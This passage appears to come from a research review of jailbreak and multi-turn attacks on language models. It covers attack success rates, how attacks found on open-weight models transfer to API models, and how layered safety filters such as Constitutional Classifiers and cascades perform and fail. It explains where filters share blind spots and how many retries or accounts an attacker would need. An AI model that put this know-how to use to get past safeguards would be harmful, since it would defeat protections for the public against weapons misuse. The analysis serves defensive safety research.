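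Using the same goals removes one problem in Cisco's comparison, but the test is still biased towards conversations. The multi-turn attacks were selected because they had already succeeded, while the single prompts came from a separate method. Choosing the categories with the lowest single-prompt success rates probably also exaggerates the gain, since some of those rates will have been low by chance. The result is consistent with a real advantage for conversations but does not show how large it is.

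Repeated attempts narrowed the differences between models, as they did in the dialogue search by Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues. Success rates measured with Llama Guard ranged from 67.7% to 83.3% with one attempt per attack and from 88.4% to 96.8% with ten.

### Biological queries and newer models

In July 2026, The Next Web's *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* reported attack success rates of up to 88%. The figures appear to come from Cisco's May survey, rather than a new survey of biological questions as the headline suggests. The article and the May survey both cover 15 models from the same five companies, and the article's range of 8% to 88% matches the May rates for all topics. The 88% rate is for Grok with reasoning turned off, although the article begins with ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini.

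The Next Web also cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that Cisco researchers obtained information about biological weapons from those three chatbots within five turns. This is evidence that such attacks can work, but the success rate is unknown without the number of attempts. It also does not show that the answers were accurate or useful enough to help someone make a weapon.

Cisco also runs a public ranking, the LLM Security Leaderboard, which it updates as it tests more models. Sambamoorthy, Chang and Conley explain that a model earns half of its score for resisting single prompts and half for resisting multi-turn attacks. They add that Cisco applies no filters of its own, but that some providers' filters cannot be turned off and may affect the results.

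The combined score hides the differences that the May survey emphasised. The formula gives Gemini 3 Pro about 54% and Nova Micro about 52% on the May results, and the leaderboard would label both "Fair". Yet multi-turn attacks succeeded 73.35% of the time on Gemini and 30.85% on Nova Micro, while single-prompt attacks succeeded 18.10% and 64.91% of the time, respectively. A company choosing a model for a chatbot should probably weigh these rates differently from one choosing a model to process single documents.

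FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, tested four models newer than those in the May survey for *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (July 2026). It estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to make each model reliably help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks, rather than reporting a success rate. The estimate was less than $300 each for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the test.

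FAR.AI's order is broadly similar to Cisco's, in which xAI and Google had the highest multi-turn attack success rates. But FAR.AI tested the safeguards around the models as well as the models' own refusals, so its results for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol do not show that training has made the underlying models more resistant to multi-turn attacks.

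## Transfer experiments from open-weight models to other models

The surveys ran a fresh attack against every model. Someone who has downloaded a model can instead develop an attack on it in private and send only the finished version to an API model. If such attacks transfer well, rate limits, logs and account bans become much less useful, because the provider never sees the failed attempts. Success rates in transfer experiments range from under 2% to 90%, partly because the experiments transfer different things.

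A fixed prompt or dialogue transfers if the same text also works on another model. A general strategy, such as gradual escalation, transfers if it works on another model with newly written messages. A trained attacker is a language model that has learned to write attacks against one model and is then used against another.

### Adversarial suffixes

Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) made the best-known claim of transfer to API models in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. Their method, GCG (Greedy Coordinate Gradient), adds a suffix of mostly meaningless text to a harmful request. Finding a suffix requires access to a model's internals, so they developed theirs on two families of open-weight models, Vicuna and Guanaco. They then added the suffixes to 388 new requests and sent these to five API models.

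| Target | Plain request | Best of three short suffixes | At least one of four suffixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8% | 47.4% | 86.6% |
| GPT-4 | 8.0% | 34.5% | 46.9% |
| PaLM 2 | 0.0% | 36.1% | 66.0% |
| Claude 1 | 0.0% | 37.6% | 47.9% |
| Claude 2 | 0.0% | 1.8% | 2.1% |

In the last column, the attacker has up to four tries per request, the fourth using a long suffix that joins the three short ones. For PaLM 2, the team also collected eight replies to each prompt and counted a success if any of them was harmful, so its 66.0% success rate is based on up to 32 replies per request. The paper's text reports higher rates than its table for GPT-3.5 (87.9%) and GPT-4 (53.6%).

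Zou and colleagues cautioned that the GPT-3.5 result may reflect Vicuna's training on ChatGPT's replies. Research on image classifiers had already found that attacks transfer better between a model and one trained to imitate it than between unrelated models. The attacks almost never worked on Claude 2, which Vicuna was not trained to imitate.

*On the Safety of Open-Sourced Large Language Models* (2023), published three months later, reports much less transfer. In its tests, GCG suffixes worked well on the Vicuna model used to find them but were much less effective on other models.

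*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) tested GCG on newer models, but for indirect prompt injection rather than jailbreaks. Software checked whether an AI agent had carried out the hidden instructions. The researchers replayed only strings that had worked at least once on Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, against seven other models.

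| Model | Strings made for one task | Strings made for many tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (source) | 61.3% | 47.5% |
| Three larger Qwen3 models | 21.7% to 24.7% | 22.3% to 36.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.9% | 7.7% |
| GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Under 2% | Under 2% |

An injection has to make an agent take a particular action, which may be harder than getting a model to write forbidden text. But that difficulty can't fully explain why the strings nearly always failed outside the Qwen family, since they kept a good part of their effect within it.

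A model may still be vulnerable to direct attacks when transferred attacks fail. When Hofer and colleagues ran TAP directly against GPT-5, the version with the highest success rate per attempt succeeded in 4.7% of attempts and at least once on 30.0% of the tasks.

### Predicting transfer between 20 open-weight models

These results raise the question of why an attack carries over to some models and not others. *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (2025) cites a finding that image classifiers tend to learn similar fragile features and so make similar mistakes. If language models also represent text in similar ways, the same jailbreak might work on several of them.

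Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, tested this idea on 20 open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, ranging from 0.5 to 70 billion parameters. They applied 33 jailbreak methods to 313 harmful requests, which gave 10,329 inputs. They collected ten replies to each input from every model, about two million in total. The StrongREJECT judge scored each reply from 0 to 1.

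They defined the strength of an input $x$ on a model $M$ as its mean score over the ten replies:

$$\mu(x,M)=\frac{1}{10}\sum_{j=1}^{10}J(r_j)$$

Here $r_j$ is the $j$-th reply and $J$ is the judge's score. Strength measures how reliably an input works over ten tries. An input counted as a success on the target if its best reply scored at least 0.5, so an input with one reply scoring 1 and nine scoring 0 would count as a success despite a strength of only 0.1.

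To measure how similar two models are, Angell and colleagues used 10,000 harmless prompts:

1. They ran every prompt through a model and recorded its internal representation of the last token, about 80% of the way through the model's layers.
2. For each prompt, they listed the 100 other prompts with the closest representations, its nearest neighbours.
3. They repeated this for a second model and compared the two sets of lists.

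A model might place a question about baking bread near questions about yeast and pizza dough. If another model does the same, the two agree about which prompts are alike. The similarity score is

$$s(A,B)=\frac{|G_A\cap G_B|}{|G_A\cup G_B|}$$

where $G_A$ contains every pairing of a prompt with one of its neighbours according to model $A$, and $G_B$ does the same for model $B$. The top of the fraction counts the pairings that both models produce, and the bottom counts those that at least one produces. If the models share 50 of the 100 neighbours for every prompt, the score is 50/150, or about 0.33. Two unrelated lists would share about one neighbour by chance, for a score near 0.005. Scores above 0.5 were rare.

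The measure compares only which prompts are neighbours, so it works for models whose representations have different sizes. Using harmless prompts keeps refusals from affecting the score.

For each pair of models, the team then used AUROC to measure how well an input's strength on the source model predicted its success on the target. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen input that succeeded on the target was stronger on the source than a randomly chosen input that failed, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 means that strength predicts success no better than chance, and 1 means that it separates successes from failures perfectly.

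An input's strength on the source model and the similarity between the source and target models both helped predict transfer. Stronger inputs were more likely to succeed on the target, and no pair of highly similar models had a low AUROC. Some dissimilar pairs also had a high AUROC, so similarity seems sufficient for this kind of transfer but not necessary. The relationship was stronger among models with at least 14 billion parameters.

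The 380 source-target pairs among the 20 models give 190 distinct comparisons, because the similarity score is the same in both directions and the team averaged the AUROC over both. Only six of the models have 14 billion parameters or more, so the tighter relationship among them is based on 15 comparisons, including four between models of the same family.

Some of the predictive power probably comes from the inputs themselves. For any pair of models, a method that works on almost every model will have high strength on the source and succeed on the target, and a useless method will fail on both. This could explain why some dissimilar pairs had a high AUROC, but not why the most similar pairs did consistently well.

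Angell and colleagues also found that making two models more similar increased transfer between them, which is evidence that similarity is a cause of transfer. They conclude that jailbreaks exploit ways of representing text that models share, rather than isolated loopholes in one model's safety training.

The AUROC measures how well strength on the source separates inputs that work on the target from those that fail. It doesn't measure how many work, so it can be high even when the success rate on the target is low. Suppose only 100 of the 10,329 inputs work on a target, and those 100 are the strongest on the source. The AUROC would be 1 even though 99% of the inputs failed.

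The study used only single prompts, so it doesn't test whether similarity matters in conversations. It may well matter there too, but each model's replies in a live conversation would lead the attack in a different direction. All 20 models were open-weight, since the similarity measure requires access to the internals of both models being compared.

### Forty dialogues replayed on API models

Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues tested whether multi-turn attacks transfer to API models. They took 40 dialogues from their search against gpt-oss-120B, all with the judge's maximum harm score of 5, and sent each one unchanged to five API models. As before, they counted a score of 4 or 5 as a success.

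| Target | Success (score 4 or 5) | 95% interval | Score of 5 | Complete refusal (score 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 36 of 40 (90%) | 77% to 96% | 11 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 28 of 40 (70%) | 55% to 82% | 9 | 2 |
| GPT-5 | 28 of 40 (70%) | 55% to 82% | 7 | 4 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 7 of 40 (17.5%) | 9% to 32% | 3 | 26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6 of 40 (15%) | 7% to 29% | 2 | 25 |

The search had generated both sides of these dialogues, so the targets' own replies could not disrupt the replay. The experiment therefore shows little about how a real conversation would transfer.

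The intervals in the table use Wilson's formula, which is more reliable than the simpler margin of error when the sample is small. For an observed rate $\hat p$ from $n$ dialogues, with $z = 1.96$ for 95% confidence, the limits are

$$\frac{\hat p+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

With 28 successes in 40, the midpoint is 0.682 and the half-width is 0.137, so the range is roughly 55% to 82%. With 7 successes, the midpoint is 0.203 and the half-width is 0.116, so the range is roughly 9% to 32%. These ranges are far apart, so the difference between the Claude models and the other three is very unlikely to be chance. Opus and Sonnet differ by one dialogue, which is too small a difference to be meaningful.

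The true uncertainty is somewhat larger. In the paper's main results, the search reached the maximum score on 36 of 50 goals, so some of the 40 dialogues probably share a goal and may succeed or fail together. The published breakdown of GPT-5's scores also adds up to only 39 dialogues.

More importantly, these are conditional rates. They describe attacks that had already succeeded completely on gpt-oss-120B, after a search of up to 100 attempts per goal. The share of all goals that an attacker could reach by this route is roughly

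$$P(\text{success on source})\times P(\text{success on target}\mid\text{success on source})$$

This is about 0.72 × 0.70, or 50% of goals, for GPT-5 and about 0.72 × 0.175, or 13%, for Opus 4.7. Both estimates assume one dialogue per goal, replayed once. An attacker who used several dialogues per goal, or replayed each one more than once, could succeed on more goals.

The standard for success was also lower on the API models. All 40 dialogues had scored 5 on gpt-oss-120B, but a 4 was enough to count as a transfer. Requiring a 5 would lower the transfer rate to 27.5% on GPT-4o-mini, 17.5% on GPT-5 and 7.5% on Opus 4.7. Most of the dialogues that transferred to GPT-5 got past its refusals but drew a less complete answer than they had from gpt-oss-120B.

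The judge was gpt-oss-120B, the same model the search had attacked, and the team did not check its scores against human labels. Judges can be much less accurate on some models than on others, so the difference between scores of 4 and 5 is uncertain. Judge error is less likely to explain the large number of complete refusals from the Claude models, because refusals are usually easy to recognise.

Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues describe the attacks as coming from a different model family and transferring across providers. That is true for Google's and Anthropic's models, but OpenAI made gpt-oss-120B as well as GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5. Shared training data or methods may have helped the dialogues work on those two models. This can't be the whole explanation, since Gemini 3 Flash had the same rate as GPT-5.

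Other studies suggest that how OpenAI's models rank depends on the attack. *JailBound* (2026) sent prompts found on Qwen2.5-14B to many other models, and transfer was lowest to OpenAI's and Anthropic's models and intermediate to Gemini. The injection strings that Hofer and colleagues found on another Qwen model also worked slightly better on Gemini than on OpenAI's or Anthropic's models. Anthropic's models were in the lowest group in all three studies. Possible reasons include their safety training and the filters covered in the next section.

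### Unequal transfer among open-weight models

Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues also replayed dialogues among the four open-weight models in their study. Each row below shows the model on which the search found the dialogues, and each column shows the model on which the team replayed them. Success again means a score of 4 or 5.

| Found on | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-70B | gpt-oss-20B | gpt-oss-120B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
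| Qwen3-8B | – | 64% | 16% | 2% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 92% | – | 8% | 6% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 82% | 70% | – | 24% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 70% | 46% | 72% | – |

The success rate of the same set of dialogues could vary widely between target models. Dialogues found on Llama-3.1-70B succeeded 92% of the time on Qwen3-8B but only 6% of the time on gpt-oss-120B. Transfer between two models could also depend heavily on direction. The rate was 70% from gpt-oss-120B to Qwen3-8B but 2% in the opposite direction.

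Much of this asymmetry probably arises because some targets are easier to attack than others. Averaged over the three sources, the dialogues succeeded 81% of the time on Qwen3-8B, 60% on Llama, 32% on gpt-oss-20B and 11% on gpt-oss-120B. The four models rank in the same order when the search attacks them directly with ten attempts per goal. *SoK* likewise warns that models with weaker safety training face a higher risk from attacks found on more advanced models.

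Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues attribute the differences in robustness mainly to developers' safety training and much less to model size. They point out that Llama-3.1-70B was more vulnerable than the smaller gpt-oss-20B and the two Claude models had nearly the same rates.

The two gpt-oss models provide a partial test of this explanation, because OpenAI released both and they presumably had similar safety training. When dialogues were moved from the larger model to the smaller, 72% worked, compared with 24% in the other direction. The published rates are all multiples of 2%, which is consistent with 50 replays per pair, and with that many the gap is far too large to be chance. If training were all that mattered, the two rates should be about equal, so something else, possibly size, must also affect transfer.

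But the table also contains evidence that a common origin matters. On gpt-oss-20B, the 72% rate compares with 8% for dialogues found on Llama and 16% for those found on Qwen. On gpt-oss-120B, dialogues found on gpt-oss-20B succeeded 24% of the time, compared with 6% for those from Llama and 2% for those from Qwen. These results are consistent with similar models sharing weaknesses, as Angell and colleagues found for single prompts, though nobody measured how similar these four models are.

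Model family does not always predict transfer well. In *JailBound*, prompts found on Qwen2.5-14B had an average transfer rate of 60.6% on Qwen3.5-9B, but they transferred better to the small Llama-3.2-1B (50.2%) than to Qwen2.5-7B (41.9%).

The Claude comparison is weak evidence against size as the explanation. The difference of 2.5 points has a margin of error of about 16 points if the two sets of replays are treated as separate samples, so the test could easily have missed a real advantage for either model. The paper likens the two Claude models to the two gpt-oss models, but elsewhere it reports that the larger gpt-oss model is consistently more robust. A better test of the training explanation would replay the same dialogues on versions of one model that differ only in their safety training.

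### Strategies and trained attackers

A defence that blocks one dialogue may not block others that use the same strategy. In their main experiment, Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues compared Crescendo, which writes new messages for each target, with a set of fixed jailbreak prompts written by people. Crescendo succeeded on 56% to 78% of goals on each of the four open-weight models. The fixed prompts succeeded on up to 100% of goals on Qwen3-8B but only 8% on gpt-oss-120B, where Crescendo succeeded on 56%.

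Crescendo's steadier results show that the strategy works on different models, but each conversation was a new attack that could adapt to the target. *SoK* comes closer to testing transfer in the strict sense, because it tried attacks found on four models, including Claude 3.7, on three targets, all open-weight. Prompts that express a general strategy, such as persuasion, were among those that transferred best. The comparison doesn't establish how well the same prompts would work on API models, since it didn't include any as targets.

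In *Not All Turns Matter*, He, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to conduct multi-turn attacks. Their method, TRACE, shares its name with the two defences described earlier. The attacker made one attempt at each goal, with up to five turns per conversation. The results are averages over three sets of harmful requests.

An attacker trained against Qwen2.5-7B succeeded 90.94% of the time on that model and 42.05% of the time on two models it wasn't trained against, gpt-oss-20b and Llama-3.1-8B. Part of this drop is because those two models are harder to attack. Comparing different attackers on the same target controls for that difference.

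| Attacker | Success on gpt-oss-20b | Success on Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20.8% | 23.2% |
| Trained against Qwen2.5-7B | 42.9% | 41.3% |
| Trained against the target itself | 80.1% | 78.4% |

On both targets, the attacker trained on a different model did about twice as well as the untrained attacker, but only about half as well as one trained on the target. Training on a different model produced a little over a third of the improvement that training on the target did.

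In two other settings, success was only eight or nine points lower on the models the attacker had not been trained on than on the one it had. These small gaps overstate how well the attacks transferred, because the two untrained-on models now included Qwen2.5-7B, the easiest of the three to attack. Against the other, these attackers did 21 and 29 points worse than an attacker trained on that model.

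He et al. also tried attackers trained only on open-weight models against GPT-4o, GPT-4.1-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the main results, success rates ranged from 68.8% to 79.7%. Another version of one attacker did better on the model it had trained against, but succeeded only 48.0% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Flash and 31.2% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. All of these rates are much higher than those for injection strings, but the attacker could read each reply before writing its next message. The four targets are also older than most of those in the dialogue replays and include no Anthropic model.

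In a related setting, *David vs. Goliath* (Nellessen and Kachman, 2026) reports that an attacker trained against an agent running on an open-weight model succeeded on 67.0% of the hardest tasks against that agent and 56.0% when the agent ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash.

In *DACE*, Yu, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained an attacker and a defender against each other. Their attacker rewrites single prompts, so the results concern trained attackers in general, not multi-turn attacks. They tested the attacker on four models not used in its training, with 600 harmful requests and GPT-4o as the judge.

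| Attacker | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 24.67% | 37.33% | 25.00% | 46.83% | 33.46% |
| MAGIC, final version | 6.67% | 25.83% | 13.33% | 11.50% | 14.33% |
| DACE, final version | 65.00% | 86.67% | 45.67% | 73.50% | 67.71% |

MAGIC, an earlier method, also trains an attacker and a defender together. Halfway through training, its attacker averaged 43.88% on the four models, but by the end it did worse than an untrained attacker. Yu and colleagues think the attacker had come to rely on a narrow set of tricks. More training against one opponent can therefore make an attacker less effective against others.

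DACE's attacker may have had more exposure to some of the four models than to others, because Yu and colleagues used Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B as starting points for defenders in the same study. Gemini and Mistral are therefore cleaner tests of transfer, and average success on those two also rose, from about 36% to 69%.

The same attacker succeeded only 5.33% of the time against the defender it had trained with, which had been learning to resist it throughout. The dialogue and injection experiments transferred only the attacks that had worked on their source models. Doing the same here would have discarded nearly all of this attacker's prompts, including many that work on other models.

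## Tests of input and output filters

Someone who develops a jailbreak on a downloaded model tests it only against that model's own refusals. An API model may also have input and output filters that the attack was not tested against during development. The transfer experiments did not separate the effect of these filters from that of safety training.

### How a request passes through a filtered system

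Providers arrange their safeguards differently, but a request to a heavily protected system goes through roughly these steps:

1. An input filter checks the request before the model answers. On Anthropic's Fable models the check covers everything the model reads, including files, search results and stored memory. As Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* explains, text that the user never typed can therefore trigger a block.
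2. The model refuses or begins to answer.
3. An output filter scores the answer while the model is writing it, and cuts it off if the score gets too high.
4. A filter with access to the whole conversation judges the new text in the light of earlier messages. Some systems combine this with the previous step.
5. The provider looks for patterns across an account's conversations, such as a user who keeps setting off the filters, and can investigate, limit or ban that user.

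An attacker who runs downloaded weights meets only the second step, and can remove that one by retraining the model.

A separate classifier may still catch an attack that gets past the model's refusals. The search for a jailbreak selects messages that make the model comply, whether or not the classifier would accept them. The classifier is trained on different data and for a different task, sorting text instead of responding to it, so framing that makes a model more likely to help may hardly change the classifier's score. An output filter also checks for the harmful information itself, which a useful answer has to contain even if a long conversation has stopped the model from refusing.

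*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence for this from a large red-teaming exercise at Anthropic. The successful attacks on a filtered model did not include well-known universal jailbreaks that work on unfiltered models.

The separation is only partial, though. Many filters are language models with extra training, and in that exercise the team had built the filters from the same model that they guarded. Angell and colleagues found that jailbreaks transfer well between similar models. They did not test filters, but a filter closely related to the model it protects may well share some of its weaknesses.

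### The arithmetic of layers

Suppose 40% of attacks pass the input filter, the model complies with 70% of those, and the output filter misses 5% of the resulting answers. If the layers err independently, the share of attacks that get through all three is

$$0.40 \times 0.70 \times 0.05 = 0.014$$

or 1.4%. The model alone would have let through 70%, so two filters with obvious flaws have lowered the success rate 50-fold.

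Independence means that getting past one layer does not change an attack's chance of getting past the next. Two filters trained on the same examples are unlikely to be independent, because both will tend to do badly on any kind of attack that was rare in those examples. In the table below, the average rate for each layer is unchanged, but one attack in ten is hard for both filters.

| Kind of attack | Share of attacks | Pass the input filter | Model complies | Output filter misses | Get through |
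|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90% | 35% | 70% | 1% | 0.2% |
| Hard for both filters | 10% | 85% | 70% | 41% | 24.4% |
| All attacks | 100% | 40% | 70% | 5% | 2.7% |

The shared blind spot nearly doubles the overall success rate, from 1.4% to 2.7%. With these three averages, the rate could reach at most 5%, if every attack that the output filter misses also got past the other two layers. When layers share weaknesses, multiplying their separately measured miss rates therefore makes a system look safer than it is. Testing each layer only on attacks that got past the previous ones avoids this error.

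Even a 1.4% success rate per attempt matters if the attacker can keep trying. The probability of at least one success in 50 independent attempts is $1-0.986^{50}$, or about 51%. At 2.7% per attempt, it is about 74%. An attacker who worked out which kind of attack the filters handle badly would need far fewer attempts.

Rate limits and bans matter for this reason. In the independent example, the filters block 86.6% of all tries (60% at the input and 26.6% at the output), so a persistent attacker is easy to notice. If the provider closes an account at the fifth block, the attacker has only about an 8% chance of succeeding before then. Reaching even odds would take about nine accounts, so the effect of bans depends on how easily one person can open that many.

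### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic's work on what it calls Constitutional Classifiers is among the most detailed published evidence on how such filters perform. Sharma and colleagues trained the first version as follows:

1. They wrote a "constitution", a list in ordinary language of the kinds of content to allow and to block. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) gives the example that recipes for mustard are allowed and recipes for mustard gas are not.
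2. A model without safety training wrote requests and answers covering every category on the list.
3. The team varied these examples by translating and rewording them and by imitating known jailbreaks. A model also generated new attacks, including some that ran over several turns.
4. They trained one classifier on the inputs and another on the outputs, and added harmless text from other sources to reduce false alarms.

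To cover a new danger, the team can change the list and generate new examples.

The output classifier has to make its decision before the answer is complete. After each token $t$ it estimates

$$p_t = P(\text{the full answer is harmful} \mid \text{the first } t \text{ tokens})$$

and the system stops the answer as soon as $p_t$ exceeds a threshold. One high score is enough, however low the others are, because the system cannot take back text that the user has already seen. The training gradually moves towards the same rule, by using the highest score so far instead of the latest one.

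For the main test, the team invited 405 people to attack a prototype that guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and about 183 actively participated. They were given ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and could earn up to $15,000 for a single jailbreak that got detailed answers to all ten. Sharma and colleagues estimated the total effort at 4,720 hours, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417. Their headline figure of "over 3,000 hours" reflects the low end of this interval, but they warn that the estimate may be too high because it relies partly on self-reported hours.

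None of the 113 reports answered all ten questions with at least half the detail that an unguarded model would give, though nine answered more than six questions at that level. No report matched the full detail of an unguarded model on more than five questions, and the best participant reached six by combining several reports. The team also found that many of the highest-scoring answers exploited weaknesses in the automated grading and were less useful than their scores implied.

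Sharma and colleagues focus on universal jailbreaks because a novice would need help with many steps of a complicated process. If each of ten steps requires a detailed answer and the attacker gets one 60% of the time, the chance of getting all ten is $0.6^{10}$, or about 0.6%. This figure is only illustrative, because it assumes that the steps are independent and that the attacker cannot keep retrying each one.

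A programming error caused what first looked like a universal jailbreak in one report. The error let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged an answer, so the filter could fail even when the classifier was right.

The team then ran a random sample of the participants' prompts on four configurations. The team counted an attack as successful if the answer had at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answer.

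| Configuration | Attack success rate, by prompt |
|---|---|
| Model without safety training | About 16% |
| Safety-trained model | About 14% |
| Safety-trained model with input filter | 2% |
| Safety-trained model with input and output filters | 0.5% |

The input filter stopped about six-sevenths of the attacks that would otherwise have worked, and the output filter stopped three-quarters of the remainder. The second figure is based only on attacks that had passed the input filter, so it accounts for any tendency of the two filters to miss the same attacks.

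Safety training seems to have almost no effect in this table, probably because the participants wrote their prompts for a filtered system. They had often changed their questions so much that even an unguarded model seldom gave a detailed answer to the original, which makes these prompts a poor test of a model's refusals.

The prototype was also unusable as a product because it would have refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic. Sharma and colleagues therefore built a second version on a smaller model, with a much longer list of permitted content. They tested it on automatically generated attacks about chemical weapons, keeping only those that succeeded against a model without safety training. Without filters, 86% of these attacks succeeded against the safety-trained model, compared with 4.4% with filters. The 86% is far higher than the 14% in the table because the weaker attacks had already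 been removed.

The improved filters refused an additional 0.38% of conversations in a sample of 5,000 and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. The increase was too small to distinguish from chance, but it was more noticeable for chemistry questions. This does not show in an average over all users, because most of them never ask about the subjects the filters cover.

In February 2025, Anthropic gave the public a week to try to get a filtered Claude 3.5 Sonnet to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on it, over more than 300,000 chat interactions. Nobody got it to answer all eight questions in the first five days. Four participants then did, but Anthropic judged that only one of them had found a universal jailbreak.

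Anthropic points out that the demonstration made things easier for attackers because an automated grader showed whether an answer was detailed enough and Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged all week. In normal operation, the company could have retrained the classifiers against the attacks users found. It could also have investigated users who repeatedly triggered the filters, an account-level defense that the demonstration did not test.

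### Filters that judge the whole exchange

The first version of Constitutional Classifiers classified requests and answers separately, so it could miss an answer that looks harmless unless read alongside the request. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) replaced the two filters with an "exchange classifier", which checks the prompt, then keeps checking the answer in the context of the conversation as the model writes it.

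In the notation of the first section, an output-only filter evaluates only $r_t$, while an exchange classifier evaluates $r_t$ together with $q_t$ and $H_{t-1}$. When the cooking assistant gave away a recipe over four replies, an output-only filter would probably have passed all of them, because each contained only a quarter of the recipe. An exchange classifier could have used the history to detect, by the fourth reply, that the user was about to have the whole recipe.

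Reading more text costs more. The exchange classifier was about 50% more expensive than the system it replaced, so Cunningham and colleagues put a cheaper filter in front of it. This arrangement is called a cascade. The first stage checks everything and passes suspicious exchanges to the second, which decides whether to block them. The average cost per request is

$$c_1 + f\,c_2$$

where $c_1$ and $c_2$ are the costs of the two stages and $f$ is the share of traffic that reaches the second. In the team's first cascade, $c_1$ was about a third of $c_2$ and $f$ about 10%, so the total was about 43% of the cost of running the second stage on everything.

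In the final version, the first stage is a probe that reuses activations the guarded model has already computed while writing, which makes $c_1$ almost zero. About 5.5% of traffic goes on to the second stage, so this cascade uses roughly an eighth of the compute of the first one. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that it adds about 1% to the compute needed to run Claude Opus 4.

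The two stages of a cascade do not multiply like the layers in the earlier example. There, an attack had to get past every layer. In a cascade it gets through if either stage misses it, so with miss rates $m_1$ and $m_2$ the overall miss rate is

$$m_1 + (1-m_1)\,m_2$$

If the first stage misses 2% of attacks and the second misses 5% of the rest, 6.9% get through, which is worse than using the second stage alone. The first stage is there to save money. Cunningham and colleagues kept its miss rate low by setting it to flag anything remotely suspicious, which was practical because a flag at this stage triggers a second check, not a refusal.

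For exchanges that reach the second stage, the final system combines the probe's score with an external classifier's, weighting them nearly equally. The team found that two external classifiers tended to score the same attacks similarly, while the probe's scores differed more from theirs, even though it had been trained on the same kind of data. Combining the probe with one external classifier also stopped more attacks than combining two external classifiers. This is direct evidence that similar filters share blind spots. The team chose the exact weights using the test data, which will have slightly inflated the result, but equal weights did almost as well.

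A probe that judges unfinished text is difficult to train because a harmful and a harmless answer may begin with the same sentence, but each training example has only one label for the whole exchange. Ordinary training would push the probe to rate that shared opening as 50% likely to be harmful. Cunningham and colleagues instead gave most weight to the points where the probe's harm score was highest, so the probe could rate an opening as harmless without penalty. They also averaged its scores over 16 tokens so that a single odd word would not stop an answer.

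The study compared four systems by counting high-risk vulnerabilities. An attack counted as one if it drew out answers at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's on more than five of eight weapons questions.

| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Red-team queries | Rate per 1,000 queries | Production requests refused | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output filters | 13 | 695,000 | 0.0187 | 0.073% | 100 |
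| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.0089 | 0.038% | 150 |
| First cascade | 5 | 569,000 | 0.0088 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Final system with probe | 1 | 198,000 | 0.0051 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The final system has the lowest rate, but that rate is based on a single vulnerability found in 198,000 queries and about 1,736 hours of red teaming. At the oldest system's rate, that many queries would produce 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, but one or none about 12% of the time. The three newer systems together had eight vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, less than half the oldest system's rate. This is better evidence that judging the whole exchange helps, although the questions, payments and guarded models also changed between tests.

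No attack got the final system to answer all eight questions in half the detail of an unguarded model. No attack in the paid programme achieved this against the first cascade either. However, expert red-teamers working outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for the first cascade, using automated tools and substantial effort. The failure of a large group of paid volunteers is therefore not reliable evidence that a system can't be jailbroken.

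The final system clearly saves compute, but it improves false refusals less than it first appears. Anthropic reports an 87% drop, from 0.38% to 0.05% of requests. But the older design refused only 0.073% when the team rebuilt it for this comparison, so most of the drop probably came from other changes, such as where they set the threshold. The final system also refused slightly more requests than the two systems before it. A rate of 0.05% means one refusal per 2,000 requests, and some of those may have been correct.

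Getting past a filter can also make the answer worse. Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on difficult science questions using two attacks designed to evade the older filters. Its accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one attack and to 49% with the other. They caution that attackers could probably find methods that reduce accuracy less, as Zhu and colleagues later did with Opus 4.6.

These results combine all kinds of attack. Some participants in the 2025 exercise used gradual escalation, but neither paper's headline figures show how much the filters help against multi-turn attacks. Cunningham and colleagues cut conversations off at 20,000 tokens in their analysis of the probe, so there is a gap in the evidence on very long conversations, where a filter has the most history to take into account.

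### An open pipeline with 0% attack success

Anthropic's filters are proprietary, so outside researchers cannot examine their components. *STACK* (McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2025) describes a comparable system that FAR.AI and the UK AI Security Institute built from open-weight models. Input and output filters guarded Qwen3-14B, and the team tested different filters against three published attacks. Each attack could try a request many times, and an answer counted as a success only if the judge gave it the maximum harm score.

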